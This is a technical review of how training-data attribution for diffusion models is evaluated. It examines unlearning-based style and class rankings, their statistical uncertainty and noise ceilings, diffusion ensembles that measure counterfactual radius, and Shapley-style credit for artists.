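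Six methods make 15 pairs on each measure, so some gaps will look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for this across all pairs, not just the ones a researcher chooses to report. The leads over the similarity baseline would remain significant after such a correction in both experiments. A lead over DAS that is not significant without the correction would not become significant with it.

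The 320 style images raise a further problem because they are related. There are 20 for each of 16 styles, and images from one style share much of their vocabulary and look. Murata and colleagues also used the same random seed for every image. If an unlearning run went badly for Crayon, it would probably cause mistakes on many Crayon images at once, so treating the images as independent understates the error. The usual remedy, which *evalci* implements, is to resample whole clusters, in this case styles.

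With clusters of 20 images in the same style, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 19r), where r is the correlation between results for two images in the same cluster. At r = 0.1 the factor is 1.7. If the two methods' errors were otherwise unrelated, unlearning's lead over the similarity baseline would then be 11.9 points, give or take 12.8, so it could be zero.

Whether to make this adjustment depends on the claim. For a claim about these 16 styles only, the choice of styles adds no uncertainty. A claim that unlearning beats similarity for styles in general rests on a sample of 16 styles, chosen alphabetically, so the evidence for it is much weaker than 320 images would suggest. Publishing top-1 agreement for each style would help, because a lead across most styles would be more persuasive than one that came from three or four.

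All these intervals also treat the trained models as fixed, so they leave out the variation from training or unlearning the models again.

### Why the Spearman correlations are low

The unlearned models' Spearman correlations are 0.239 on the styles and 0.265 on the classes, much closer to no agreement than to full agreement. Murata and colleagues argue that this measure deserves less attention than the others because it gives the less informative groups at the bottom of the ranking as much weight as those at the top. They say people who want attribution for copyright, compensation or debugging mainly need the most influential groups.

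In their example, Wang and colleagues' method beats the similarity baseline on Spearman correlation, 0.147 against 0.117, although it almost never finds the top style. The general point is right, but the example is weaker than it looks. For random rankings of 16 styles, the Spearman correlation of a single image has a standard deviation of 0.26, so an average over 320 images has a standard error of about 0.014. The gap of 0.03 between the two methods is only about one and a half standard errors of the difference, before allowing for clustering. Unlearning's lead over both methods is far larger.

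It helps to know how much correlation a method would get from the top group alone. Suppose a method always put the right group first and ordered all the others at random. The average Spearman correlation would be

3 / (N + 1)

which is 0.273 for 10 classes and 0.176 for 16 styles. On the classes, this imaginary method, which knows nothing below first place, would score slightly higher than the unlearned models do. They find the top class for 72.7% of the images, and that alone accounts for about 0.20 of their 0.265. On the styles, finding the top style 45.6% of the time accounts for only 0.08 of the 0.239. Some of the remainder comes from images on which the top style landed near the top without being first, but probably not most of it.

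The results for top-3 overlap are similar. On the classes, the unlearned models' top three include an average of 1.43 of the gold ranking's top three. Excluding the top class leaves between 0.51 and 0.70 for the second and third classes together, compared with about 0.5 if the other classes were ordered at random. We can only give a range because the figure depends on how often the top class came second or third, which the mean reciprocal rank limits but doesn't determine. On the styles, the corresponding figure is between 0.42 and 0.76, compared with about 0.3 for random ordering.

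So the rankings from the unlearned models seem to recover little of the gold order of the CIFAR-10 classes after the first, and rather more of the order of the styles, which makes the styles' lower Spearman correlation the more impressive of the two. This is surprising, since the classes have the cleaner gold ranking and the unlearning method with the better theoretical justification. Perhaps second and third place mean more for the styles. Several styles may influence an image that mixes watercolour with splattered paint, whereas frogs, deer and cats may have almost no influence on a picture of a ship, and their order would then be close to arbitrary. But the evidence on the styles comes from one set of unlearned models, and choosing substitute styles uniformly at random lowered the correlation to 0.104, about what the top style alone would produce.

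The table below puts the unlearned models' results on a common scale, on which 0% is a random order and 100% is perfect agreement.

| Measure | Styles | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 agreement | 42% | 70% |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 47% | 71% |
| NDCG@3 | 40% (if the gain is linear) | 54% |
| Top-3 overlap | 27% | 25% |
| RBO | 25% | 35% |
| Spearman correlation | 24% | 27% |

RBO is closer to Spearman correlation here than to top-1 agreement, although Murata and colleagues count it among the measures that emphasise the top of the ranking. With p = 0.9 and 16 styles, the first three depths carry only a third of the total weight. A smaller p would give the top ranks more weight.

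Whether the low correlations matter depends on how the ranking is used. Top-1 agreement is the right measure for finding the main contributor to an image, and the order of the other artists is irrelevant. The lower places would also be irrelevant if a company paid only the top-ranked artist for each image. If it shared payment among several artists, however, the payments would depend on the part of the ranking that the unlearned models reproduce worst. Murata and colleagues list fair compensation among the uses that justify top-heavy measures, but this holds only when the top-ranked artist alone is paid.

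### Naming the style in the prompt

The style test lacks an obvious baseline, which is to name the style that the prompt was meant to evoke. Murata and colleagues made every query image from the descriptors of one style, so every image has one. This baseline would need no unlearning, embedding or access to the model, only the prompt, which a company attributing its own generator's output would normally have.

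The paper doesn't report how often the prompted style comes first in the 320 gold rankings, though anyone who has them could count this in a few minutes. If the share is 80%, naming the prompted style would easily beat the unlearned models' 45.6%, and the experiment would show that unlearning recovers, with errors, something already known from the prompt. If the share is only 30%, the gold ranking contains much that the prompt doesn't reveal, and 45.6% is more impressive. The lower figure is possible because of the shared descriptors and the images that mix styles.

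The baseline matters particularly for this unlearning method, which unlearns Dapple by changing the model's response to prompts containing Dapple's descriptors. The model's response to a query prompt made from those descriptors should therefore change a lot, whatever retraining would have done. Some of the agreement with the gold ranking may come from this overlap in wording. Looking only at images whose top style in the gold ranking differs from the prompted style would show whether unlearning can find an influence that the prompt doesn't mention.

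CIFAR-10 has no prompts, but an image classifier's label for each picture is a close equivalent. The similarity baseline is a crude version of such a classifier, since it compares each image with the average embedding of 100 training pictures per class. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 would probably recognise the classes more reliably. If the most influential class is nearly always the one in the picture, that classifier could outdo both unlearning and DAS.

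Another useful baseline would be a fixed ranking that puts the styles in the same order for every image, for example by their average place in the gold rankings of the other images. Its top-1 agreement would probably be poor, because it could not adapt to individual images. But if some retrained models fit every image a little worse than others do, the styles they were trained without would rank higher for every image, and a fixed ranking might reach a Spearman correlation not far below 0.239.

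## How repeatable the gold ranking is

Murata and colleagues ran each retraining once and used the resulting order of the styles as the reference. Training is random, so retraining on the same data with different seeds would give somewhat different removal scores and sometimes a different order. They don't report a second set of retrained models, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement between unlearning and retraining is due to unlearning.

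### What can change between runs

The full model's seed doesn't affect how the styles rank for a given image. The full model's ELBO appears in every removal score for that image, so a change in it raises or lowers all the scores together. The gold ranking is therefore the order of the retrained models' ELBOs, lowest first. The seed can still change the sign of a score, and it affects which query images there are to rank.

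The retrained models can vary between runs. On CIFAR-10 they start from random weights. The style models all start from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which removes that source of variation, but the order of the pictures, the noise draws, the random horizontal flips and the choice of caption descriptors can still differ.

The choice of checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) also matters, because the weights keep changing during training and Murata and colleagues scored only the final ones. They held the style models' learning rate constant to the end, which lets the weights drift, but they also kept a running average of the weights, which should reduce the drift.

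| Source of variation | How to measure it | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the score | Score the same models with new noise | 3 h (styles), 1 h (classes) |
| Checkpoint | Score other late checkpoints, if saved | The same for each checkpoint |
| Data order and training noise | Retrain from the same starting weights | 43 h (styles), 207 h (classes) |
| Initialisation | Retrain from new starting weights | 207 h (classes only) |
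| Group boundaries | Retrain with some pictures regrouped | 43 h (styles), 207 h (classes) |

Using more query images averages out sampling error but not training noise. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) points out that all the queries share the same training runs, so their errors are correlated. If the model without Crayon happens to be slightly worse overall, Crayon will rank too high for all 320 images.

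This makes the Spearman correlations less certain than you would expect from the number of images. In the extreme case, the retrained models' quirks would put the styles in one fixed order for every image, and the unlearned models' quirks would put them in another. Two unrelated orders of 16 styles have a correlation of zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.26, however many images there are. The real case is surely less extreme, but some of the unlearned models' correlation of 0.239 could be due to this kind of chance.

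### Why small scores suffer first

Suppose each style has an expected removal score, the average over many retrainings, and each run adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. If one style's expected score exceeds another's by g, the chance that a single gold ranking puts them in the wrong order is

Φ( −g / (σ√2) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies this to the invented example with four styles, treating its scores of 40, 12, 1 and −2 as the expected ones and setting σ to 4.

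| Neighbouring styles | Gap | Wrong order in one gold ranking | Two gold rankings disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubism, Dadaism | 28 | Almost never | Almost never |
| Dadaism, Crayon | 11 | 2.6% | 5% |
| Crayon, Bricks | 3 | 30% | 42% |

Guessing would produce 50% in the last column, so the order of Crayon and Bricks means very little. Most groups probably have little effect on any given image, so the lower places of a real gold ranking may be mostly noise.

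If everything below first place were noise, two gold rankings would have an average Spearman correlation of at most 0.27 on the classes and 0.18 on the styles, the same as the imaginary method that identifies only the top group. In that case, the unlearned models' result on the classes would be about as good as retraining. On the styles, the unlearned models scored above 0.18, so the lower places there probably contain some repeatable information, unless chance differences between training runs explain the higher score.

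### How noisy leave-one-out retraining can be

The best evidence on this kind of noise comes from removing single training images, where the effects are smallest. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) treats a trained model as one draw from a probability distribution over models, so the influence of a training image is also random, with a mean and a variance.

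The experiments used small image classifiers trained on 150 handwritten digits or 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, then retrained without each picture in turn. Each training run was repeated ten times, and the last five checkpoints from each repeat gave 50 samples with the picture and 50 without. For each pair of training and test pictures, a statistical test then checked whether the average influence differed from zero.

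| Average p-value | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Different starting weights | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 0.025 | 0.487 |

A p-value below 0.05 is the usual sign of a real effect, so in three of the four cases the typical influence was indistinguishable from noise. The values are better for comparing set-ups than as exact probabilities, because pure noise should average 0.5 in a well-calibrated test and one of these averages is far above that. This may be because the runs with and without a picture shared their starting weights.

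The digit results suggest that giving all the retrained models the same starting weights could make a gold ranking more repeatable, but the ranking would then describe only models with that start. A fixed start isn't always enough. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the small network with a larger vision transformer and trained only small added layers, the average p-value on the digits rose from 0.025 to 0.786, even though only the data order varied.

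Nguyen and colleagues recommend evaluating attribution methods only on pairs whose influence clearly exceeds the noise. They found few such pairs. The equivalent here would be to judge unlearning only on images whose top style leads by a clear margin. Removing 400 or 5,000 pictures should have a much larger effect than removing one, so many more images should qualify, at least for first place.

### Influence as a change in a distribution

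Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, build the randomness into the definition of influence. Let m be some measurement of a trained model, such as the ELBO it gives an image. Retraining many times gives a distribution of m, and the influence of some data is the difference between its distributions with and without that data:

influence = Δ( distribution of m with the data, distribution of m without it )

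The function Δ can be the difference in means, the difference in variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must shift to become the other. Which data counts as most influential can depend on this choice. In a small regression example, removing one training point moved the average prediction the most, while removing another moved it only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between runs.

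On this account, the removal score estimates a difference in means from one training run with the style and one without it. It can't detect a style whose removal mainly makes the model's results for an image vary more between runs.

The paper also answers earlier criticism that influence functions fail to predict leave-one-out retraining. Removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of training results, so it takes many runs to detect the change. A method can therefore predict the distribution well and still correlate poorly with a single noisy retraining. Similarly, if the unlearned models reverse the order of frogs and cats for a picture of a ship, that may not be an error, because retraining may not rank those two classes in a repeatable order.

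### The noise ceiling

The noise ceiling is the agreement between two gold rankings from independently trained sets of models. An unlearning method that imitated retraining perfectly would match the gold ranking only this often, because its models would be like another random set of retrained models. Murata and colleagues report no noise ceiling, so readers can compare their scores with chance but not with the highest score a method could realistically reach.

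For correlations, Vary and colleagues give a formula for the effect of the noise. Let λ be the variance of the training noise divided by the variance of the expected scores, and let R be the number of retrainings averaged for each score. Then

measured correlation = noise-free correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

This applies to a method's ordinary (Pearson) correlation with the retraining scores. Two independent sets of retraining scores are both noisy, so their correlation is lower still:

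noise ceiling = 1 / (1 + λ/R)

A method that predicted the expected scores exactly would add no noise of its own, so it could exceed this ceiling, but only up to the ceiling's square root. If the ceiling were 0.5, such a method would reach 0.71.

Vary and colleagues measured λ by training 20 or 40 models on each of 300 or 400 random halves of a dataset. The other columns follow from the formulas.

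| Models | λ | Best measured correlation, one run | Best, five runs | Noise ceiling, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier, from scratch | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| BERT, fine-tuned to match questions and answers | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

The fine-tuned models are much less noisy, which is encouraging for the style models, though the tasks also differ. None of these values should carry over directly to the gold ranking, because random halves of a dataset all contain the same kinds of data, so the expected scores differ less between them than when a whole class is missing. Still, averaging at least five retrainings is common in this kind of evaluation, and Murata and colleagues used one.

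In their earlier study of image diffusion models, Mlodozeniec and colleagues measured a ceiling for attribution methods. They averaged retraining results over several seeds to get a target, then scored both the attribution methods and a single exact retraining against it. The retraining's score shows how well a method could do if it replaced its estimates with one real training run.

### What the published results imply

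The published results set a loose lower limit on the ceiling for top-1 agreement. Suppose that, for some image, retraining puts trucks first in a share m of runs, more often than any other class. On average, no method can match the top class of a single gold ranking more often than m. Two gold rankings both put trucks first in m² of cases, and they may also agree on another class.

The unlearned models match the top class for 72.7% of the CIFAR-10 images, so m must average at least about 0.727. Two gold rankings should then agree for at least 0.727², or 53%, of the images. For the styles, the unlearned models' 45.6% gives a lower limit of only 21%. (Both calculations assume that the unlearned models weren't simply lucky with this set of retrained models.)

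These limits leave a wide range of possible ceilings. If the ceiling for the styles were 50%, the unlearned models would be nearly as good as a second set of retrained models. If it were 95%, the unlearned models would get about half the images wrong for reasons that have little to do with training noise. The 68.3% agreement between the ELBO and likelihood rankings on CIFAR-10 doesn't narrow this range, because both rankings come from the same ten retrained models.

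### Estimating the ceiling

The most direct way to measure repeatability is to train a second set of retrained models and compare the two gold rankings using the same six measures. This doesn't require a second full model. Training and scoring the second set would take about 46 hours on one H100 for the styles, the same as the first set, and about 208 hours for the classes. A third set would provide three pairs of rankings to compare instead of one, which would give some idea of how uncertain the ceiling is. More query images would not replace a third set, because they would all depend on the same training runs.

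Two sets are also enough to estimate λ for an image:

noise variance = ½ · variance, over the styles, of (first score − second score)

A shift that affects all styles equally cancels out. Averaging each style's two scores and subtracting half the noise variance from the variance of those averages gives the variance of the expected scores.

Suppose a second set of models in the four-style example gave scores of 36, 19, −2 and 3. The estimated noise variance is 15.5, the variance of the expected scores is 315, and λ is 0.05. The formula then gives a ceiling of 0.95, but the Spearman correlation is only 0.8 because Crayon and Bricks have swapped places. Cubism's large score accounts for most of the variance, so λ is small despite the noise among the lower scores. Because a single λ can make a ranking look more repeatable than it is, it is useful to compare the rankings directly.

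Repeating four of the 16 style models would take about 11 hours and give a rough estimate of the noise variance. Vary and colleagues reproduced the usual five-run evaluation with two runs per subset, and cut the total number of retrainings by a factor of two to five. But they had hundreds of subsets to pool, while a gold ranking has only 10 or 16 groups.

### The seed of the model being unlearned

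The unlearned models also depend on a training seed, because they all start from one full model. Lanyon and colleagues studied this with image classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 and on a version that merges its 100 classes into 20. They compared two ways of running an evaluation. In one, they trained a single model and unlearned it with eleven different seeds. In the other, they trained eleven models with different seeds and unlearned each once.

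The results could differ greatly, especially for two deterministic methods, SSD and LFSSD. These always return the same unlearned model from the same starting model, so repeating the unlearning shows no variation at all. Across the eleven trained models, however, their accuracy on the forget and retain sets varied more than that of the other methods. Lanyon and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the variance of an unlearning result Z, where S is the training seed:

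variance of Z = variance, over S, of the average Z + average, over S, of the variance of Z given S

Repeating the unlearning from one model provides information only about the second term, and only for that model. The study compared one instance of each design per dataset, so it shows the risk exists but doesn't measure how common it is.

In *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a method that alters training images could preserve accuracy during unlearning. They used three seeds and compared each unlearned model with one retrained under the same seed. The method met their criterion with one seed and failed with the other two.

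Murata and colleagues used one full model, one set of unlearned models and one set of retrained models in each main comparison. Repeating the unlearning from the same full model would be worth doing, and would take about an hour for the classes and seven hours for the styles. But it wouldn't show how the result depends on the full model.

### Pictures in the wrong group

A gold ranking also depends on which pictures belong to which group. When Murata and colleagues randomly moved 250 pictures from each CIFAR-10 class into other groups and retrained the models, all four of these methods matched the top class in the new gold ranking less often.

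| Method | Same top class, correct groups | Same top class, 5% misplaced | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned models | 72.7% | 67.3% | −5.4 |
| DAS | 71.6% | 66.6% | −5.0 |
| Similarity baseline | 66.2% | 60.6% | −5.6 |
| D-TRAK | 60.9% | 58.1% | −2.8 |

Part of the fall probably comes from weaker removals. A model retrained without the truck group still trains on 250 trucks, so it fits a generated truck better than a model trained on no trucks would. The removal score for trucks therefore shrinks towards the others, and noise is more likely to change which class comes first.

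The test changed the training runs as well as the groups, so some of the fall could come from the new runs. Retraining the ten models on the correct groups would separate the two effects. The unlearning settings were also tuned on the first gold ranking and might suit it better than any other, but this can't be the main explanation for the fall, because the similarity baseline fell just as far without any such tuning.

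Random misplacement is also milder than the misattribution found in art collections. A misattributed painting usually resembles the credited artist's work, so real errors would tend to blur the differences between artists who are already hard to tell apart.

The models from this test could provide a first estimate of the noise ceiling without more training. They are a second set of ten retrained models, and Murata and colleagues have already scored both sets on 2,048 generated images, though they don't report the share of images for which the two gold rankings agree on the top class. This share would probably be somewhat below the true ceiling, since the misplaced pictures also cause some disagreement.

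## When removing one artist changes almost nothing

A gold ranking always puts some style first, even if none of the styles made much difference to the image. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, asked whether removing any single artist would noticeably change a generated picture. They used works by real artists, hundreds in one collection and thousands in another, and concluded that it often would not if the generator was trained on enough data.

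Retraining once for every artist would have taken far too long, so the researchers built a generator that let them remove any artist without retraining.

### Switching an artist off

Dai and Gifford's generator, which they call a diffusion ensemble, consists of about two dozen separate diffusion models, each trained on a different selection of the artists. At every denoising step, all the models receive the same noisy picture, and the ensemble averages their predictions. To remove an artist, Dai and Gifford drop every model that trained on that artist's pictures and generate the image again from the same noise with the remaining models. The removal is exact because those models never trained on the artist's work.

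The selections have to overlap in the right way, or dropping one artist's components might remove someone else too. Dai and Gifford prevent this by giving each artist a codeword, a string of 0s and 1s with one digit per component. A component trains on an artist if the artist's codeword has a 1 in that component's place. Every artist gets a different codeword, and all the codewords contain the same number of 1s. Four components with two 1s per codeword can handle six artists:

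| Artist | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Dropping components 1 and 2 removes artist A. Artist B's work still contributes through component 3, and artist F's through components 3 and 4. Removing any one artist leaves every other artist with at least one component. B would disappear along with A only if every component trained on B had also trained on A. Since each artist has the same number of components, A and B would then have identical codewords, which the design rules out.

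The number of available codewords grows very quickly. With n components and half of the digits set to 1, it is

n! / ((n/2)!)² ≈ 2ⁿ / √(πn/2)

so each added component nearly doubles the number of artists the ensemble can handle. Twelve components are enough for 924 artists, and 22 are enough for 705,432. Handling N artists therefore takes only a little more than log₂ N components, compared with N retrained models. An earlier version of the study, Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, used 22 or 24 components in each of its main ensembles.

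The method saves training time but not generation time, because the ensemble has to regenerate every query image for each artist. This took days with 50,000 removable units.

### The counterfactual radius

Let y be a generated image, and let y₋ᵢ be the image that the ensemble produces from the same noise without unit i. A unit can be a single picture or a group, such as all the works of one artist. The counterfactual radius of y is the largest change that any one removal produces:

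radius(y) = maximum over i of distance(y, y₋ᵢ)

Dai and Gifford call an image unattributable if its radius is close to zero, meaning that no single unit was necessary for the image. They measure distance mainly by the pixel-by-pixel difference and by the difference between OpenCLIP embeddings, which depends more on what the pictures show.

They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, including handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of celebrities (CelebA) and art. A unit was one image in 16 of the ensembles, one person in six and one artist in two. They generated 25 to 100 images from each ensemble and averaged the radii. The average fell with the size of the training set roughly as a power law:

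average radius ≈ a · (number of training images)^(−b), with a and b positive

On logarithmic scales this is a straight line. The size of the training set explains 85% of the variation in the pixel radius (R² = 0.85) and 59% of the variation in the OpenCLIP radius. Dai and Gifford call the decline attribution decay. In the preprint, they extended the line to 100 million images and got a pixel radius of about 7. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a typical change of less than 2% of the brightness range. But the largest training set they used was about 600 times smaller, so this is a guess about commercial generators.

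Removing an artist drops about half of the components, which must change the picture somewhat even if the artist didn't matter. A small radius is therefore convincing, because it includes this extra change. A large radius is harder to interpret, because components that each trained on a few hundred pictures probably disagree a good deal, and dropping half of them could alter the image whoever the artist was. Dai and Gifford found that the median change also falls as the training set grows, though less clearly than the maximum, so part of the decline may come from larger ensembles being more stable.

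They checked this by retraining ordinary diffusion models, which have no components to drop. They trained one model on 256 MNIST images and another on 1,024, then retrained once for each image left out, for a total of 1,282 models. The radius was again smaller for the larger training set. This confirms that the decline isn't just a product of the ensemble design, though only for tiny images and a fourfold increase in data.

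There is only indirect evidence on whether ensembles and retrained models agree about which training image mattered. In Dai and Gifford's preprint, the eight most influential training images according to the ensemble included at least one of the eight most similar images for 272 of 1,024 generated digits. The count was 283 with retrained models and would be about 159 by chance. The two kinds of removal therefore identify visually similar images about equally often, though not necessarily the same ones.

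The radius might also decline because one unit is a smaller share of a larger dataset. To rule this out, Dai and Gifford divided MNIST at random into 96 units, so that each removal took away about 1% of the data at every size. The radius still fell as the dataset grew from 256 to 8,192 images. However, each unit at the larger size contained about 85 assorted digits. Removing these should matter much less than removing 85 pictures that share a distinctive look, so the check is weak evidence about artists or styles.

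The preprint also describes images with a radius of exactly zero, which is possible only when pixels have a few fixed values. Of 3,731 digits generated in pure black and white, 14 stayed identical in every pixel under every removal. The ensemble was unusual, according to the preprint. Each component trained on only a tenth of the data, so a removal dropped about a tenth of the components instead of half, and the units of removal were 190 random bundles of digits. The 14 images show that fully unattributable outputs exist, but the 0.4% rate doesn't carry over to other generators.

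### Two ensembles of artists

The published study gives two examples of the artist result. In the first, an ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks generated a picture whose closest match in the training data was *Man in Prayer*, a 15th-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Without Campin's works, the same noise produced a clearly different picture. In the second, an ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks generated a landscape whose closest match was *View of Castel Gandolfo* by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's works left the picture almost unchanged.

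Across all the sampled images, the radius was much smaller in the larger ensemble (p < 10⁻²²). Chance variation in which images were generated doesn't explain this difference, but the size of the training set may not be the cause, because the two ensembles also differ in other ways. The preprint gives the details, and its counts match those in the published study.

| | MetFaces | Landscapes | ArtBench |
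|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 1,336 | 6,414 | 50,000 |
| Artists | 744 | 946 | 2,108 |
| Pictures per artist | 1.8 | 6.8 | 23.7 |
| Content | Faces from artworks | Landscapes from ArtBench | Art of many kinds |
| Network | Smaller | Smaller | Larger |
| Dropout | None | None | 10% |
| In the published study | Yes | No | Yes |

Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which usually makes the network rely less on individual examples. This alone could shrink the radius. The MetFaces ensemble also produced blurry pictures. Two ensembles are too few to separate the effect of size from those of subject matter, network and dropout. The Landscapes ensemble would make a somewhat better comparison with ArtBench because its pictures come from the same collection, but it contains only one kind of subject and has the same network differences.

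The evidence for attribution decay in groups is stronger for people than for artists. All six ensembles with people as units used CelebA, and the radius fell sharply between the smallest and largest training sets. It also fell when Dai and Gifford trained ensembles on 10,627 and 162,770 CelebA photographs for the same number of epochs. Artists probably behave similarly, but showing this would require training several ensembles on increasingly large samples of artists from ArtBench, with everything else fixed.

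The study's best-known picture shows one generated image surrounded by the versions that result from removing each of 744 artists. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) printed it. The picture needs similar care in interpretation because the number of artists shows that it comes from the ensemble trained on MetFaces, the smaller of the two ensembles and the one in which removing an artist makes more difference.

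### When resemblance points to the wrong artist

The Jones example also shows why attributing an image to the closest training picture can mislead. The generated landscape resembled Jones's painting, yet the ensemble produced almost the same landscape without it. Dai and Gifford measured how often this happens. They attributed each generated image to the unit containing the most similar training image, removed that unit, and generated the image again. If the new image was still closest to the removed unit, they counted the original attribution as false.

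Removals can also change the closest match by accident. To allow for this, they repeated the procedure with a randomly chosen unit. Let p₁ be the share of images whose attribution stays the same after removing the attributed unit, and p₂ the share whose attribution stays the same after removing a random other unit. Then

false attribution rate = p₁ / p₂

If the attribution survives for 60 of 100 images in the first case and 80 of 100 in the second, the rate is 75%. The formula assumes that accidental changes are equally likely whether or not the attribution was correct, which is only roughly true. The rate rose with training set size across the 24 ensembles, and did so almost without interruption in two further series of 62 ensembles, one trained on MNIST and one on pictures of clothing.

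Similarity scores can fail to distinguish one real artist's style from another's, let alone show what caused a generated image. In *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, Frochte (2026) evaluated the Contrastive Style Descriptor (CSD), an embedding trained to recognise artistic style, on 1,645 works by 89 artists. For 20 of the artists, the typical similarity among their own works was lower than their similarity to the works of some other artist. Isaac Levitan's landscapes, for example, were closer to Ivan Shishkin's than to one another. Most of the 20 were borderline cases, but CSD could still do very badly on generated imitations of artists who failed this test. Frochte asked four image generators to imitate four artists who passed the test and four who failed it. CSD ranked the intended artist first for 88 of 95 images in the first group and for 1 of 92 in the second.

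Three general-purpose embeddings, including CLIP, also had trouble separating artists from the same tradition. The similarity baseline that came fairly close to unlearning on UnlearnCanvas might therefore do much worse on real painters, whose styles are less distinct than Fotor's presets.

### Redundancy

Dai and Gifford conjecture that attribution decays because large datasets are redundant. Many pictures teach the same features, so the network can learn them without any particular picture. They predict that removing duplicates from the training data might make outputs easier to attribute. A more direct test would be to add imitators to a dataset and check whether the radius for the original artist shrinks, but they don't report one.

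Redundancy also affects the gold ranking. When two artists' pictures are nearly identical, removing either artist alone changes little, even if the two together have a large influence. In the following invented example, Anna and Bruno paint almost identical harbour scenes, while Clara's pictures contribute something else to the query image.

| Artists missing from the training data | ELBO of the image | Loss compared with the full model |
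|---|---|---|
| None | −1000 | 0 |
| Anna | −1002 | 2 |
| Bruno | −1002 | 2 |
| Clara | −1010 | 10 |
| Anna and Clara | −1012 | 12 |
| Bruno and Clara | −1012 | 12 |
| Anna and Bruno | −1032 | 32 |
| All three | −1042 | 42 |

Leave-one-artist-out retraining gives Clara a removal score of 10 and gives Anna and Bruno 2 each, so Clara comes first in the gold ranking. Yet removing Anna and Bruno together does more than three times as much damage as removing Clara. Both low scores are correct, because when only Anna or only Bruno is removed, the generator can still learn harbour scenes from the other.

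The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, treats the same numbers differently. Imagine that the artists join the training data one at a time, in every possible order:

Shapley value(k) = average, over all orders, of the rise in ELBO when artist k joins

Anna raises the ELBO by 30 in the half of the orders where she joins before Bruno, and by only 2 in the half where she joins after him. Her Shapley value is therefore 16, as is Bruno's. Clara always adds 10, so she now ranks last. The three values sum to 42, the difference in ELBO between having all three artists and having none.

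The removal score measures what would change if Anna alone withdrew from the existing dataset. The Shapley value divides credit by averaging each artist's effect over many datasets that nobody has trained on. An engineer checking an unlearned model needs the removal score, whereas someone sharing out royalties might well prefer the Shapley value. A hundred interchangeable painters would each have a removal score near zero, so a payment scheme based on removal would give them almost nothing. Shapley values would split the credit for their shared style equally among them.

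Exact Shapley values require a model for every subset of the artists. For the 16 styles in Murata and colleagues' test, that would mean 65,536 models, or about 20 years of training on one H100. Sampling only some of the orders in which artists can be added reduces the work. Murata and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Lu and colleagues that computes Shapley-style credit for diffusion models, using pruning and fine-tuning to evaluate subsets faster. This method assigns credit for the model as a whole, not for individual images. Murata and colleagues suggest Shapley-style scores for future work on groups.

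### How much of an artist's work a generator needs

If other pictures can stand in for one artist's work, a generator might be able to imitate a painter without having trained on paintings. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2025) trained a text-to-image model on 9.11 million photographs, after filtering out pictures that contained art. They also trained the image compressor from scratch and used a text encoder that had never processed images. They then fine-tuned a small add-on network for each of 17 artists, using 9 to 50 paintings per artist.

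In a user study, people judged the photograph-trained model's pictures closer to the artist's style than pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name in 76.2% of comparisons. They preferred the photograph-trained model in only 31.5% of comparisons with a stronger method that built on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and borrowed the style from reference images. Large collections of art therefore help, but a generator can learn a recognisable style from about 20 paintings without them.

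Ren and colleagues inspected 10,000 of the images that passed the filter and found art in about 0.7%, mostly sculptures, logos and installation art. They found no paintings, though a sample of that size could easily miss as many as 2,700 in the full set. Even so, the filtered set has a much smaller share of art than Stable Diffusion's training data, where they estimate that about a third of the images contain art.

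A generator can evidently learn much of what it needs to imitate a painter, such as how to draw trees, boats and crowds, from photographs, which fits the redundancy explanation. But the distinctive style came from the artist's own paintings, and nothing else in the data could replace them, so leaving them out of the fine-tuning would have removed the style. An artist's influence can therefore range from close to zero to decisive, depending on what else is in the dataset.

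Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Images Does It Take?*, estimated how many of an artist's images the original training data must contain before a prompt with the artist's name produces a recognisable imitation. They counted the training images for two sets of 400 artists, generated 1,000 pictures per artist, and looked for the count at which similarity to the artist's real work jumped. For art styles, this imitation threshold was between 208 and 416 images, depending on the generator and whether the artists were classical or modern.

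The figure is far higher than Ren and colleagues' estimate of about 20 paintings because a few hundred images are a tiny share of the hundreds of millions used in the original training, while fine-tuning uses only a handful. Verma and colleagues also trained models on controlled numbers of images of new concepts, and the resulting thresholds were within about 10% of their estimates.

Their main method assumes that the presence of other artists in the data doesn't affect how well the generator imitates a given one. Redundancy would violate this assumption, because a painter with many followers might be easy to imitate from far fewer of the painter's own images. Verma and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that their style embedding separates artists accurately, but that embedding is CSD, which failed for 20 of Frochte's 89 artists.

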